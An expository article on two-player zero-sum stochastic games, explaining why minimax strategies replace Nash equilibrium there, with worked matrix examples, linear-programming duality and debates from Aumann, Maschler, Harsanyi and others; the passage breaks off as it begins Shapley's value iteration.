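# Two-Player Zero-Sum Stochastic Games under Uncertainty: Why Minimax Strategies Take the Place of Nash Equilibrium, and How They Are Computed

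## The game, its payoffs and what the players are assumed to know

A two-player zero-sum stochastic game is a contest over many stages in which one player gains what the other loses. At each stage the game is in some situation, called its state. Both players act, one pays the other, and their actions and chance together determine the next state. Shapley introduced the model in *Stochastic Games* (1953), and Solan and Vieille call it the first general dynamic model of a game in *Stochastic games* (2015).

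Stochastic games include two simpler models as special cases. If there is only one state, the players repeat the same one-stage game. If there is only one player, the game is a Markov decision process, the standard model of planning when chance affects the results. A planner who faces only chance can maximise an expected payoff because the probabilities are part of the problem, but the problem gives no probabilities for an opponent's choices. One response is to ask what payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. Another is to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of plans in which each is a best reply to the other. In zero-sum games these two ideas nearly coincide, and careful definitions are needed to see where they differ.

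### States, actions and stages

The game has a finite set S of states. In state s, player 1 chooses an action a from a finite set A(s) and player 2 chooses an action b from a finite set B(s). Player 2 then pays player 1 the stage payoff r(s, a, b); if it is negative, player 1 pays player 2. The next state is s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a, b), which depends only on the current state and actions. Mertens and Neyman (1982), in *Stochastic games have a value*, imagine a referee who draws the next state.

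Renault (2019), in *A tutorial on Zero-sum Stochastic Games*, sets out the order of events. Both players know the initial state s₁. They choose a₁ and b₁ simultaneously, the payment follows, and both actions become public. The referee draws s₂ and announces it, the players choose again, and so on. Before acting at stage t, each player has therefore seen the history

hₜ = (s₁, a₁, b₁, …, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, bₜ₋₁, sₜ).

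A game is concurrent if the players choose their actions at the same time. In a turn-based game, each state belongs to one player, who alone chooses the action there. *Strategy Complexity of Reachability in Countable Stochastic 2-Player Games* treats turn-based games as a subclass of concurrent games, and Markov decision processes as turn-based games in which only one player ever has a choice to make.

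One of Renault's examples is small enough to keep in mind. Player 1 picks a row and player 2 a column:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0, and play again | 1 now and for ever |
| **B** | 1 now and for ever | 0 now and for ever |

Formally, the game has three states: the open one shown in the table and two absorbing states, which play never leaves. Player 1 receives 1 at every stage in one absorbing state and 0 in the other. The game stays in the open state only if the players choose (T, L). Each cell of this table leads to a single state with certainty, but in the general model a cell can lead to several states with different probabilities.

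### Strategies

A pure strategy names one action for every possible history. Even small games have a great many pure strategies. In a game with one state and two actions for each player, there is one history before stage 1, 4 before stage 2 and 16 before stage 3, so a pure strategy for three stages specifies 21 actions. Player 1 therefore has 2²¹ pure strategies, a little over two million.

Players can randomise in two ways. With a mixed strategy, a player picks one pure strategy by lottery before play begins and then follows it. With a behaviour strategy, the player randomises afresh at each stage, using action probabilities that may depend on the history. In the three-stage game above, a behaviour strategy requires 21 probabilities instead of a lottery over two million pure strategies.

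A player who remembers the past loses nothing by randomising one move at a time, because each new randomisation can depend on the earlier ones and so reproduce any lottery over plans. Sorin, in *Classification and Basic Tools*, states this result, Kuhn's theorem, for stochastic games: every mixed strategy has a behaviour strategy that gives the same probabilities over plays against any strategy of the opponent, and vice versa. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) points out that memory is essential. Suppose a player wants to go left twice with probability 1/2 and right twice with probability 1/2. A player who remembers the first move can repeat it, but one who has forgotten it must toss a second, independent coin and will sometimes go left and then right.

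Two restricted classes of strategies matter throughout the theory. Markov strategies use only the current state and the stage number, while stationary strategies use only the current state. In Renault's example, a stationary strategy for player 1 is a single number, the probability of playing T while the game is open. Below, σ stands for any strategy of player 1 and τ for any strategy of player 2.

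### Three ways to score a play

An initial state s and a pair (σ, τ) determine the probability of every play, and hence of every stream of stage payoffs r₁, r₂, r₃, …. To judge how well a player did, we need to turn the stream into a single number. Suppose that in Renault's example the players choose (T, L) twice and then (T, R). Player 1's payoffs are then 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, …, and the three usual rules give the following scores.

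| Rule | Payoff to player 1 | Score of 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, … |
|---|---|---|
| n stages | Gₙ = E[(r₁ + … + rₙ)/n] | 0.8 for n = 10 |
| Discounted | Gᵧ = E[(1 − γ)(r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …)] | 0.81 for γ = 0.9 |
| Long-run average | G∞ = E[lim inf (r₁ + … + rₙ)/n] | 1 |

Here E is the expected value and γ is the discount factor, with 0 ≤ γ < 1. A small γ makes player 1 impatient, so at γ = 0.5 the same stream scores only 0.25. The two lost stages don't affect the long-run average, which would be the same even if two million stages were lost.

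The factor (1 − γ) keeps discounted payoffs on the scale of a single stage, so a constant stage payoff of 5 is worth 5 under all three rules. Raghavan, in *Finite-Step Algorithms for Single-Controller and Perfect Information Stochastic Games*, omits the factor and uses the plain discounted sum. He writes β for the discount factor, and at β = 0.5 his values are twice the normalised ones. Renault and Sorin include the factor but write it as λ, so in their notation patient players have λ close to 0.

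Shapley himself had no discount factor. In his set-up, which Kalogiannis (2021), in *Shapley’s Stochastic Games*, lays out, every pair of actions in every state carries some positive probability of ending the game. If that probability is never below q, and no stage payoff exceeds M in size, the expected total is at most

M + (1 − q)M + (1 − q)²M + … = M/q.

If the game ends with the same probability 1 − γ after every stage, stage t takes place with probability γᵗ⁻¹, which is the weight that discounting gives it. Raghavan notes that the analysis of terminating and discounted games is equivalent, and later authors have mostly worked with discounting.

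The long-run average is defined with a "lim inf" because the running average of the payoffs may not converge. If the payoffs come in blocks of length 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, alternately all ones and all zeros, the running average keeps swinging between values near 2/3 and values near 1/3. Its lim inf is 1/3 and its lim sup is 2/3. Mertens and Neyman take the lim inf for each play and then the expected value, as in the table. Vrieze (1987), in *Stochastic games with finite state and action spaces*, averages the expected payoffs and then takes the lim inf, which can give player 1 a higher score for the same pair of strategies.

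A more demanding approach to long games looks for a single strategy that does nearly as well as possible in every sufficiently long n-stage game, without the player knowing n. Player 1 can uniformly guarantee v if, for every ε > 0, player 1 has a strategy that secures at least v − ε in all sufficiently long games. If player 2 can similarly hold player 1 to at most v + ε, then v is the uniform value. *Stochastic Games with Limited Public Memory* (2025) attributes the difficulty of long-run play to the players having to weigh the present against the future without a final date or discount factor.

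### Guarantee, value and equilibrium in one matrix game

Everything about guarantees already shows up in a game with a single stage. A matrix game is a table of player 1's payoffs, with one row for each action of player 1 and one column for each action of player 2. For example:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 3 | −1 |
| **Bottom** | −1 | 1 |

A strategy guarantees the worst payoff it can produce. If player 1 picks a row, either row can produce −1, so the most player 1 can guarantee is −1, the maximin over pure strategies. Player 2 may have to pay 3 after choosing Left and 1 after choosing Right, so the lowest limit player 2 can put on the payment by picking a column is 1, the minimax over pure strategies. Pure strategies therefore leave a gap between the −1 that player 1 can guarantee and the limit of 1 that player 2 can enforce.

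Now let player 1 choose Top with probability x. The expected payoff is

- against Left: 3x − (1 − x) = 4x − 1
- against Right: −x + (1 − x) = 1 − 2x

If Player 1 plays Top with probability x, the expected payoff is 4x − 1 against one column and 1 − 2x against the other. Player 1's guarantee is the smaller of the two, since Player 2 can only average them by mixing the columns. As x increases, 4x − 1 rises and 1 − 2x falls, so the guarantee is largest where they are equal, at x = 1/3. Player 1 can therefore guarantee a payoff of 1/3 by playing Top with probability 1/3.

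The table is symmetric, so player 2's calculation has the same form. If player 2 chooses Left with probability y, Top yields 4y − 1 and Bottom yields 1 − 2y. Player 2 minimizes the larger of the two by again choosing y = 1/3, where both equal 1/3.

Player 1 can guarantee an expected payoff of 1/3, and player 2 can prevent player 1 from getting more on average. This makes 1/3 the value of the game. The two mixtures (1/3, 2/3) are called minimax or optimal strategies, and "minimax" is used for both players even though player 1 is maximising a minimum. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that every matrix game has a value if the players can use mixed strategies.

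A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best responses to each other, meaning that each does as well as possible against the other. The pair just found is an equilibrium. But being a best response is a much weaker property than guaranteeing the value. Against player 2's mixture, Top and Bottom both yield 1/3, so always playing Top is also a best response, but it guarantees only −1, player 1's payoff if player 2 switches to Right.

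To carry these definitions over to a stochastic game, replace rows and columns by whole strategies and the entries of the table by G(s; σ, τ), where G is any of the three scoring rules. Starting from state s, player 1 can guarantee anything below

sup over σ of [inf over τ of G(s; σ, τ)],

and player 2 can hold player 1 to anything above

inf over τ of [sup over σ of G(s; σ, τ)].

Sup and inf replace maximum and minimum because, with infinitely many strategies, there may be no best one. The first number never exceeds the second because, for any σ and τ, the payoff G(s; σ, τ) is at least the amount σ guarantees and at most the upper limit τ enforces. If the two numbers are equal for every starting state, the game has a value v(s), written vₙ(s), vᵧ(s) or v∞(s) depending on the scoring rule. A strategy is ε-optimal if it guarantees its player the value to within ε.

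Renault's example also shows that optimal play can depend on how many stages are left. With one stage left, player 1 should play T with probability 1/2, which guarantees 1/2. With two stages left, (T, L) brings 0 now and a one-stage game worth 1/2, (T, R) and (B, L) each bring a total of 2, and (B, R) brings 0. If player 1 plays T with probability x, the expected total is 2 − 3x/2 against L and 2x against R. These are equal at x = 4/7, which gives a total of 8/7, or 4/7 per stage. Player 1's optimal strategy in the two-stage game is therefore Markov but not stationary, since it plays T with probability 4/7 at the first stage and, if (T, L) was played, with probability 1/2 at the second.

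### What each player knows

In Shapley's standard model, each player knows:

- **The rules:** the states, the actions available in each, the stage payoffs and the transition probabilities. The players also know how the play will be scored, including n or γ where there is one.
- **The current state**, before choosing an action.
- **The past:** every earlier state and both players' earlier actions, and hence every payment so far.

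A player does not know the action that the opponent is choosing at that moment, or the opponent's strategy.

These are strong assumptions, and not every result uses all of them. Sorin observes that a player with an ε-optimal Markov strategy needs to know only the current state and the date to play it. Whether the players choose their current actions in secret, however, greatly affects the payoff. In the matrix game above, player 1 gets 1/3 when both choose in secret. If player 2 could see the row before choosing a column, player 1 would get −1. If player 1 could see the column first, player 2 would choose Right and player 1 would get 1. The values of these two turn-based games are the pure maximin and minimax of the matrix game.

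"Uncertainty" in such a game can mean three things. The mildest is chance. Neither player knows which state the referee will draw next, but both know the probabilities, so they lose nothing by taking expected values.

A player may not see the state or the opponent's actions, and then has to work from signals. In Shapley's model, the only thing hidden from a player is the opponent's current action, which is revealed as soon as both have moved. Players see less in later models. *Asymptotic Value in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Vanishing Stage Duration* (2024) mentions state-blind games, in which the players never see the state. Sorin warns that the usual method of solving the game state by state is unavailable once the state is no longer public.

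Each player is also ignorant of the opponent's plan, even when both can see every state and every past action. Player 1 cannot compute the expected payoff of σ without knowing τ, and the rules give no probabilities for τ. If player 2 announced a stationary strategy, player 1 would face an ordinary Markov decision process. Vrieze reports Monash's more general result that, against any announced behaviour strategy, player 1 has no need to randomise. Suppose that in the matrix game player 2 announces an even mixture of Left and Right. Top then yields 1 on average and Bottom 0, so player 1 should always play Top. If player 2 had announced the minimax mixture instead, knowing it would not have helped player 1, who could still get no more than 1/3 on average.

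Player 1's minimax mixture earns exactly 1/3 on average against every strategy of player 2, including the even mixture, against which Top would earn 1. If player 1 has good reason to expect the even mixture, playing safe therefore gives up 2/3 on average. But if player 1 plays Top and player 2 plays Right, player 1 loses 1.

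## From 1928: why minimax strategies take the place of Nash equilibrium

Von Neumann proved the minimax theorem in 1928, more than twenty years before Nash defined equilibrium for games in general. In a two-player zero-sum game both ideas lead to the same pairs of strategies, so the choice between them hardly matters for computing a solution. It matters much more for why a player would use that solution. A minimax strategy guarantees the player the value of the game whatever the opponent does, whereas a strategy chosen only because it is a best response relies on the opponent playing the other half of the equilibrium.

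### The minimax theorem from linear programming

Write M(x, y) for player 1's expected payoff in a matrix game when player 1 uses the mixed strategy x and player 2 uses y. Von Neumann's theorem is

max over x of [min over y of M(x, y)] = min over y of [max over x of M(x, y)].

The left side is the most player 1 can guarantee and the right side is the lowest limit player 2 can enforce. About two decades later, von Neumann and George Dantzig, the founder of linear programming, realised in conversation that the theorem follows from a fact about linear programs. Solving a linear program means maximising or minimising a linear expression subject to linear inequalities.

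In *Games, Decision, and Computation*, Daskalakis (2015) analyzes a game in which two presidential candidates each choose a campaign theme. The entries of the payoff matrix are the row candidate's gains, in millions of voters.

| | Morality | Tax cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **Economy** | 3 | −1 |
| **Society** | −2 | 1 |

Suppose the row candidate had to announce a mixture and let the other react. An even mixture would be a poor choice, because the other candidate would answer with tax cuts and the row candidate would gain nothing on average. The best announcement puts probability x₁ on Economy and x₂ on Society so as to maximise z, subject to

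- 3x₁ − 2x₂ ≥ z
- −x₁ + x₂ ≥ z
- x₁ + x₂ = 1, with x₁ and x₂ not negative.

The first two lines cover the two possible reactions, so z is what the row candidate gains at worst. The solution is x₁ = 3/7, x₂ = 4/7 and z = 1/7. To see that no announcement does better, multiply the first inequality by 2/7 and the second by 5/7 and add them:

z ≤ (2/7)(3x₁ − 2x₂) + (5/7)(−x₁ + x₂) = (x₁ + x₂)/7 = 1/7.

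The weights 2/7 and 5/7 are also the column candidate's best mixture, and this is no accident. For any weights y₁ and y₂ that are not negative and add up to 1, the same step gives

z ≤ x₁(3y₁ − y₂) + x₂(−2y₁ + y₂).

The right side is at most the larger of the two brackets. Those brackets are what the column candidate would lose to Economy and to Society after announcing the mixture (y₁, y₂). So finding the weights that give the lowest upper bound on z is the same problem as finding the column candidate's best announcement.

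This second program is the dual of the first. By the strong duality theorem, a linear program with a finite optimum has the same optimal value as its dual. In every matrix game, therefore, the most that one player can guarantee equals the lowest limit that the other can enforce.

Each candidate set up a program by assuming the worst case, without guessing the other's plans. The resulting mixed strategies are nevertheless best responses to each other.

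Linear programming also makes matrix games easy to solve. Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, whereas finding a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game appears to be much harder. Conversely, as Daskalakis recounts, Adler later found a method for turning any linear program into a zero-sum game. Dantzig had already proposed such a method, but knew that it did not always work.

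### Why the equilibria are exactly the optimal pairs

The next argument applies to a single stage and to a whole stochastic game under any of the scoring rules. G(σ, τ) denotes player 1's expected payoff from a fixed starting state.

Suppose that the game has value v and that σ\* and τ\* are optimal. Then

G(σ\*, τ) ≥ v for every τ, and G(σ, τ\*) ≤ v for every σ.

Putting τ\* into the first inequality and σ\* into the second gives G(σ\*, τ\*) = v. Player 1 cannot get more than v against τ\*, and player 2 cannot reduce the payoff below v against σ\*, so the pair is an equilibrium.

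Conversely, suppose that (σ\*, τ\*) is an equilibrium with payoff g. Neither player has a better reply, so

G(σ, τ\*) ≤ g ≤ G(σ\*, τ) for every σ and τ.

The zero-sum assumption is needed for the inequality on the right. Player 2 has no better reply to σ\* than τ\*, and in a zero-sum game this means that no reply leaves player 1 with less than g, so σ\* guarantees g. By the inequality on the left, τ\* holds player 1 to at most g. Player 1 can never guarantee more than player 2 can hold them to, so g is the value and both strategies are optimal.

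Every equilibrium therefore has the same payoff. If (σ₁, τ₁) and (σ₂, τ₂) are equilibria, all four strategies are optimal, so (σ₁, τ₂) is an equilibrium too. This means the players don't need to agree on which equilibrium to play.

The second half of the proof shows that an equilibrium consists of optimal strategies, so a game that has a value but only ε-optimal strategies has no equilibrium. This happens in some stochastic games with long-run average payoffs, but never in matrix games.

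### Two friends and two equilibria

The proof fails when the players' interests partly coincide. In the Battle of the Sexes, two friends choose separately between the theatre and a football match. Each wants company, but the row player prefers the theatre and the column player prefers football. The row player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Theatre | Football |
|---|---|---|
| **Theatre** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
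| **Football** | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

If the row player goes to the theatre with probability x, the expected payoff is 2x when the column player chooses the theatre and 1 − x when the column player chooses football. These are equal at x = 1/3, so the row player can guarantee 2/3. The column player can hold the row player's expected payoff to 2/3 by going to the theatre with probability 1/3.

There are three equilibria. Both friends can go to the theatre, for payoffs of 2 and 1, or both can go to football, for 1 and 2. In the third, each chooses their own favourite with probability 2/3, and each gets 2/3 on average. The payoff now depends on the equilibrium, and strategies taken from different equilibria do not form an equilibrium together. If the row player goes to the theatre and the column player goes to football, both get 0, although each is playing an equilibrium strategy.

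The cautious strategies don't form an equilibrium here either. If both friends play them, each gets 2/3, but the row player could get 4/3 by always going to the theatre, because the column player is there two times out of three.

The mixed equilibrium gives the row player an expected payoff of 2/3, which a maximin strategy would guarantee. But the row player's equilibrium mixture guarantees only 1/3, the expected payoff if the friend always chooses football. In a zero-sum game, by contrast, every equilibrium strategy guarantees the player's equilibrium payoff.

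### What the players have to know

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, Aumann and Brandenburger (1995) asked what two players would have to know to justify a prediction that they will be in equilibrium. They call a player rational if the player maximises expected payoff given his or her beliefs. If every player is rational, knows his or her own payoffs and knows what the others will do, the choices form an equilibrium by definition. But players who move at the same time don't normally know each other's choices.

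Their main result for two players assumes that the players know each other's conjectures rather than each other's choices. A player's conjecture is the probability they assign to each of the opponent's actions. If each player knows both players' payoffs, knows that the other is rational and knows the other's conjecture, then the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

The proof is short. If player 2 gives positive probability to an action of player 1, that action must be a best response to player 1's conjecture, because player 2 knows player 1's payoffs and conjecture and knows that player 1 is rational. The same holds with the players swapped. Each conjecture therefore gives positive probability only to best responses to the other, which is the definition of an equilibrium. Neither player needs to know that the other knows any of this. With three or more players, the conditions are stronger.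 The players' beliefs must come from a common prior, so that they differ only because the players have different information. The conjectures must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, since players can reach an equilibrium by accident. But Aumann and Brandenburger give examples showing that none of them can be dropped or much weakened. Knowing the opponent's conjecture seems the hardest condition to satisfy. In the friends' game, each friend can know everything about the other's tastes and good sense and still have no idea which outing the other expects.

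A player who wants a guaranteed minimum payoff can use a maximin strategy. Kono (2013), in *Nash Equilibrium vs. Maximin Strategy*, points out that a player can compute this strategy from his or her own payoff table alone, without assuming that the opponent will judge rationally.

| | To be sure of the value | For the conjectures to form an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Own payoffs | must know | must know |
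| Opponent's payoffs | need not know | must know |
| Opponent's rationality | need not know | must know |
| Opponent's conjecture | need not know | must know |
| Tossing a coin | usually necessary | unnecessary |

The last row comes from two interpretations of a mixed strategy. For Aumann and Brandenburger, each player chooses a definite action, and the probabilities describe the opponent's uncertainty about that action. A player who wants a guarantee, however, usually has to actually randomise and keep the result secret until both players have moved.

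### An opponent who sees it coming

A player needs a reason to settle for v beyond being sure of getting it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern (1944) argued that the opponent's choices cannot, from the player's point of view, "be described by statistical assumptions", because the opponent follows rational principles too (quoted in Ismail, 2014, *Maximin equilibrium*).

Their argument assumes player 1 believes that, whatever player 1 does, player 2 will correctly foresee the expected payment and will not stick to a strategy that looks worse than another.

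1. Player 2 knows that a minimax strategy would keep the payment down to v.
2. If player 2 foresaw a payment above v, player 2 would switch to that strategy.
3. Player 1 can therefore expect at most v from any strategy.
4. Player 1's own minimax strategy brings at least v, so no other strategy is better.

In the matrix game from the first section, player 1 receives 3 at (Top, Left), 1 at (Bottom, Right) and −1 in the other two cells. If player 2 foresees Top, player 2 will play Right, and player 1 will receive −1. If player 1 instead uses the minimax mixture, playing Top with probability 1/3, the expected payoff is 1/3 whichever column player 2 chooses.

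The assumption about player 2 is strong because it has to hold for every strategy player 1 might adopt, including one chosen in private at the last moment. Opponents who can predict that well must be rare. Even with this assumption, the conclusion is weak. No strategy beats the minimax strategy, but another may do equally well if player 1 is certain that it will bring v.

Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, shows why this reasoning is specific to zero-sum games. Suppose each player knows that the other is rational and will hold correct beliefs. In the friends' game, the row player reasons that the friend will correctly predict any choice and respond to it, so the row player should choose the theatre. By the same reasoning, the column player should choose football. They end up in different places, so at least one of them was wrong or irrational,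 which contradicts the assumption. Ismail also constructs a game with only one equilibrium in which the same contradiction appears, so having several equilibria is not its only cause.

In a two-player zero-sum game, a player whose opponent will predict their strategy and respond to it does best by maximising their worst-case payoff. Both players therefore choose minimax strategies. These strategies are best responses to each other, so both players can be rational and predict each other correctly.

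The contradiction does depend on the row player's debatable assumption that the friend's belief would change with the row player's choice. Aumann and Brandenburger instead treat beliefs as fixed before anyone chooses. Then, if both friends expect the theatre and both go there, they are rational, their beliefs are correct, and there is no contradiction. In a zero-sum game, the minimax pair leads to no contradiction under either treatment of beliefs.

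### Playing on beliefs instead

Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, rejected this style of argument. They held that a player should treat an opponent's choice like any other uncertain event, assign probabilities to it using the available evidence, and choose the action with the highest expected payoff. It then matters much less whether the game is zero-sum, and more whether the players meet once or repeatedly, presumably because repeated play gives them something to learn from.

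Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replied that they were ignoring information. Game theory's solutions are meant for rational players who expect each other to be rational, and a player who knows this about the opponent ought to use it. He added that the theory can help players form sensible expectations even when they do not expect complete rationality.

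In the Top and Bottom game, the information helps less than Harsanyi's reply suggests. Top is player 1's best response to Left, Left is player 2's best response to Bottom, Bottom is player 1's best response to Right, and Right is player 2's best response to Top. Rationality alone therefore rules out none of the four actions, since each can be backed by a chain of beliefs in which both players are rational and expect each other to be. To reach the minimax strategies, the players must also have correct beliefs, and Kadane and Larkey fairly ask where a player would get them.

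Aumann and Dreze (2005) describe a difficulty with their own approach too, in *Assessing Strategic Risk*. The standard way to measure someone's subjective probability of rain is to offer them bets on rain, which works because the bets don't affect the weather. But a bet on what an opponent will do changes the options in the game, so the opponent may act differently. Aumann and Dreze avoid this problem by using only a player's preferences among the strategies actually available, the possible outcomes, and lotteries over both. If these preferences meet some consistency conditions, the player ranks strategies by expected utility for some set of probabilities over the opponent's choices. They conclude that consistent decisions follow the same logic against nature and against an adversary.

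On this approach, a game's worth to player 1 depends on player 1's beliefs. In the Top and Bottom game, the better of the two rows has an expected payoff of at least 1/3 whatever probability player 1 gives to Left, and exactly 1/3 only if that probability is 1/3. A player who acts on beliefs therefore never expects less than the minimax value, but may get less.

Minimax play can also be justified without relying on equilibrium. *A neo Bayesian foundation of the maxmin value for two-person zero-sum games* (1994) derives it from axioms about one person's preferences. A person who satisfies these axioms ranks every option by the maxmin value of a corresponding matrix game, which makes minimax a coherent attitude to uncertainty. However, someone with good information about the opponent need not accept the axioms.

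### What the guarantee costs

The strongest practical argument for Kadane and Larkey's view is that minimax fails to exploit an opponent who plays badly. If player 2 always plays Left in the Top and Bottom game, the minimax strategy earns 1/3 per game, while the best response, Top, earns 3. By playing minimax, player 1 gives up 8/3 per game to guard against a switch that player 2 may never make. Mixtures of the two strategies earn more than minimax against Left but protect less against a switch.

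| Probability of Top | Payoff if player 2 always plays Left | Guaranteed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2/3 | 5/3 | −1/3 |
| 1 | 3 | −1 |

For each unit of guaranteed payoff that player 1 gives up, player 1 gains two units against Left. Suppose player 1 thinks there is a probability p that the opponent is stuck on Left and expects Right otherwise. Top is then worth 3p − (1 − p) = 4p − 1, which is more than the guaranteed 1/3 when p exceeds 1/3, so player 1 doesn't need to be very confident to prefer Top. In repeated play, though, an opponent could choose Left for a while to lure player 1 into playing Top.

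In this game the minimax strategy gains nothing from player 2's mistakes, because it earns 1/3 against both columns. It can gain from mistakes in games with columns that a good opponent would never use. For example, if player 2 had a third column that gave player 1 a payoff of 2 in either row, the same minimax strategy would earn 2 whenever player 2 chose that column.

A player's minimax strategies can differ in how well they exploit an opponent's blunder. *E-Bayesian Solutions of Zero-Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974) gives a simple example. Player 1 can stop the game for a payoff of 0 or let player 2 decide whether player 1 wins 1 or loses 1. If given the choice, player 2 should make player 1 lose. But letting player 1 win half the time is also a minimax strategy, since player 1 still cannot expect more than 0.

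The definition doesn't rule this out because it measures payoffs before play starts, when player 2 can assume that player 1 will stop. Miltersen and Sørensen (2007) avoid such careless choices by solving a sequence of linear programs to find a proper equilibrium, in which players allow for mistakes and treat worse mistakes as much less likely. The method runs in polynomial time, and the player keeps the full guarantee.

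### When a plan meets new information

A more troubling objection came from people who accepted minimax play in matrix games. A game with several moves becomes a matrix game if each row or column is a complete plan, and by Kuhn's theorem, a player with perfect memory can carry out an optimal mixture of plans move by move. The usual conclusion was that a player should do so. In *Some Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, Aumann and Maschler (1972) gave examples that they believed "cast doubt on these conclusions".

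Kono describes the structure of one of them. A chance move comes first, and only player 1 sees the result. After one result both players choose, but after the other only player 2 does, without knowing which result occurred.

The Top and Bottom game can supply some numbers. Toss a fair coin. After heads, the two players play that game. After tails, player 1 has nothing to do, and player 2 pays 0 for Left and 1 for Right. If player 1 plans to play Top with probability x after heads, the expected payoff before the toss is

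- against Left: ½(4x − 1)
- against Right: ½(1 − 2x) + ½.

These are equal at x = 1/2, where both are 1/2, the value of the whole game. Suppose the coin lands heads and player 1 sees it. From then on, playing Top with probability 1/2 guarantees only 0, while playing it with probability 1/3 would guarantee 1/3.

| Probability of Top after heads | Guarantee before the toss | Guarantee once player 1 sees heads |
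|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Before the toss, a poor result against Right after heads doesn't matter much, because player 2 loses 1 by playing Right if the coin lands tails. Once the coin has landed heads, player 1 can no longer count on that compensation. Sticking to the plan then seems to add risk without any gain, because Top and Bottom both yield 1/3 after heads against player 2's optimal strategy, which plays Left with probability 1/3.

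But if player 2 knew that player 1 would switch after heads, player 2 would always play Left, and player 1 would get 1/6 on average instead of 1/2. So player 1 would like to commit to the plan before the toss, despite wanting to abandon it after heads.

This conflict is a general feature of worst-case reasoning. *A note on Kuhn's Theorem with ambiguity averse players* (Aryal and Stauber, 2014) gives an example in which a player considers a range of probabilities possible and prepares for the worst of them. Before play, the worst case is that the player never gets to move, so the plan ignores a rarer danger. When the player's turn comes, that danger becomes the worst case, and the best choice changes from always playing one action to playing it with probability 1/102. A player with a single set of probabilities, updated correctly, would never have to revise the plan this way.

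Player 2, who lacks the information, can face the same problem. *Behavioral Strategies in Zero Sum Games in Extensive Form* (Ponssard, 1974) uses a small poker game in which player 1 gets a high or a low card with equal probability and can drop out or raise by one or two units. Player 2 does not see the card and can answer a raise by dropping out or calling. If player 1 drops out, nobody pays. If player 2 drops out, player 2 pays 1. After calling a large raise, player 2 loses 3 if the card is high and wins 2 if it is low. After calling a small raise, player 2 loses 2 if the card is high and wins 1 if it is low.

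Player 1's optimal strategy is to make the large raise with every high card and to bluff with it on two thirds of the low ones. Player 2 should call a large raise one time in three. Player 2 could always drop out instead and be certain to pay only 1, whereas the optimal strategy pays an average of 5/3 if player 1 never bluffs.

If player 2 always dropped out, player 1 would raise with every card and collect 1 each time. Player 2's optimal strategy limits the average payment to 5/6, even if player 1 never bluffs, because player 2 then pays 5/3 on the high cards and nothing on the low ones. This limit applies to the average over deals, as seen from the start of the game, and not to a player who already faces a large raise.

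Ponssard concluded that the minimax principle is essentially suited to the static form of a game, in which players make all their plans in advance. He did not think equilibrium was a safe replacement. A good player 1 never makes the small raise, so if one occurs, player 2 knows only that player 1 has made a mistake. To keep the guarantee for the whole game, player 2 must drop out with a probability between 1/3 and 1/2. Mixing like this is a best response only if the chance of a high card is exactly 2/3, and player 2 has no way to know from the game that it is.

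If player 2 thinks that most such mistakes come from high cards, player 2 expects to lose less by always dropping out. But a player 1 who knew this would make small raises with low cards and large ones with high cards, and would collect 4/3 on average. In his other paper of that year, Ponssard called these two views of player 1 the "stupid opponent" and the "tricky opponent", and said that the choice between them depends on the practical setting.

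In *Some Further Thoughts on the Minimax Principle*, Davis (1974) also took up the questions that Aumann and Maschler had raised about what had "long been considered settled". Much later, Kono argued that player 1 should recalculate the worst case after learning the result of the chance move, and that equilibrium analysis is the wrong tool there. In the coin game, this means playing Top with probability 1/3 after heads, which is sensible if player 2 cannot predict it but loses player 1 two thirds of the value if player 2 can.

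Once player 1 has seen heads, the two players are no longer in a zero-sum game from their own points of view. Player 1 cares only about the payoff after heads, while player 2 still averages over heads and tails. Ismail discusses a general-sum game equivalent to one in Aumann and Maschler's paper:

| | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 5, 1 | 1, 5 |
| **b** | 1, 13 | 5, 1 |

The only equilibrium gives the row player 3 and the column player 4, and each could guarantee the same amount with a maximin strategy. Yet the row player's equilibrium strategy, playing a with probability 3/4, guarantees only 2. Harsanyi had argued in 1966 that players should choose maximin in such games. Aumann and Maschler did not know what to recommend, though maximin seemed preferable to them. Seven (2026) continues the discussion in *Maximin vs Nash*, which presents joint work with Shaun Hargreaves Heap comparing the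 payoffs players actually get from each approach as well as the guarantees.

The case for caution does not hold in general outside zero-sum games, as Ismail shows by adding a third action for each player. If only one player uses it, that player gets 0 and the other loses a tiny amount ε. If both use it, both get 0. The old equilibrium, with its payoffs of 3 and 4, remains, but the new action is now the only maximin strategy, and the guarantee has fallen to 0. A cautious row player gives up 3 for fear that the column player will give up 4 to inflict a loss of ε. This fear is reasonable in a zero-sum game, where whatever hurts one player benefits the other.

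The conflict between early and late guarantees does not arise in Shapley's stochastic games. In the coin game and the poker game, one player learns something that the other does not. In Shapley's model, both players know the same things at the start of every stage, and the rest of the game is itself zero-sum. A player can therefore use a strategy that is minimax from every state onwards, and has no reason to change it on reaching any of them.

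## 1953: Shapley's theorem and value iteration

In terms of discounted payoffs, Shapley proved in 1953 that every two-player zero-sum stochastic game with finitely many states and actions has a value from every starting state, and that each player has a stationary strategy that is optimal from all of them. A player can therefore guarantee the value by using one fixed probability distribution over actions for each state, regardless of earlier play or how many stages have passed.

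Solan and Vieille describe Shapley's result as the existence of a stationary equilibrium, which is equivalent in a zero-sum game. But Shapley determined the value of each state and then derived the strategies from those values, rather than searching for a pair of mutual best responses. His proof also provides an algorithm, value iteration.

### From a long game to a matrix game

Suppose the players knew what each state s′ would be worth at the next stage, and call this number f(s′). The present stage would then be an ordinary matrix game. If the players choose a and b in state s, player 1 collects today's payoff with weight 1 − γ and, on average, the worth of the next state with weight γ:

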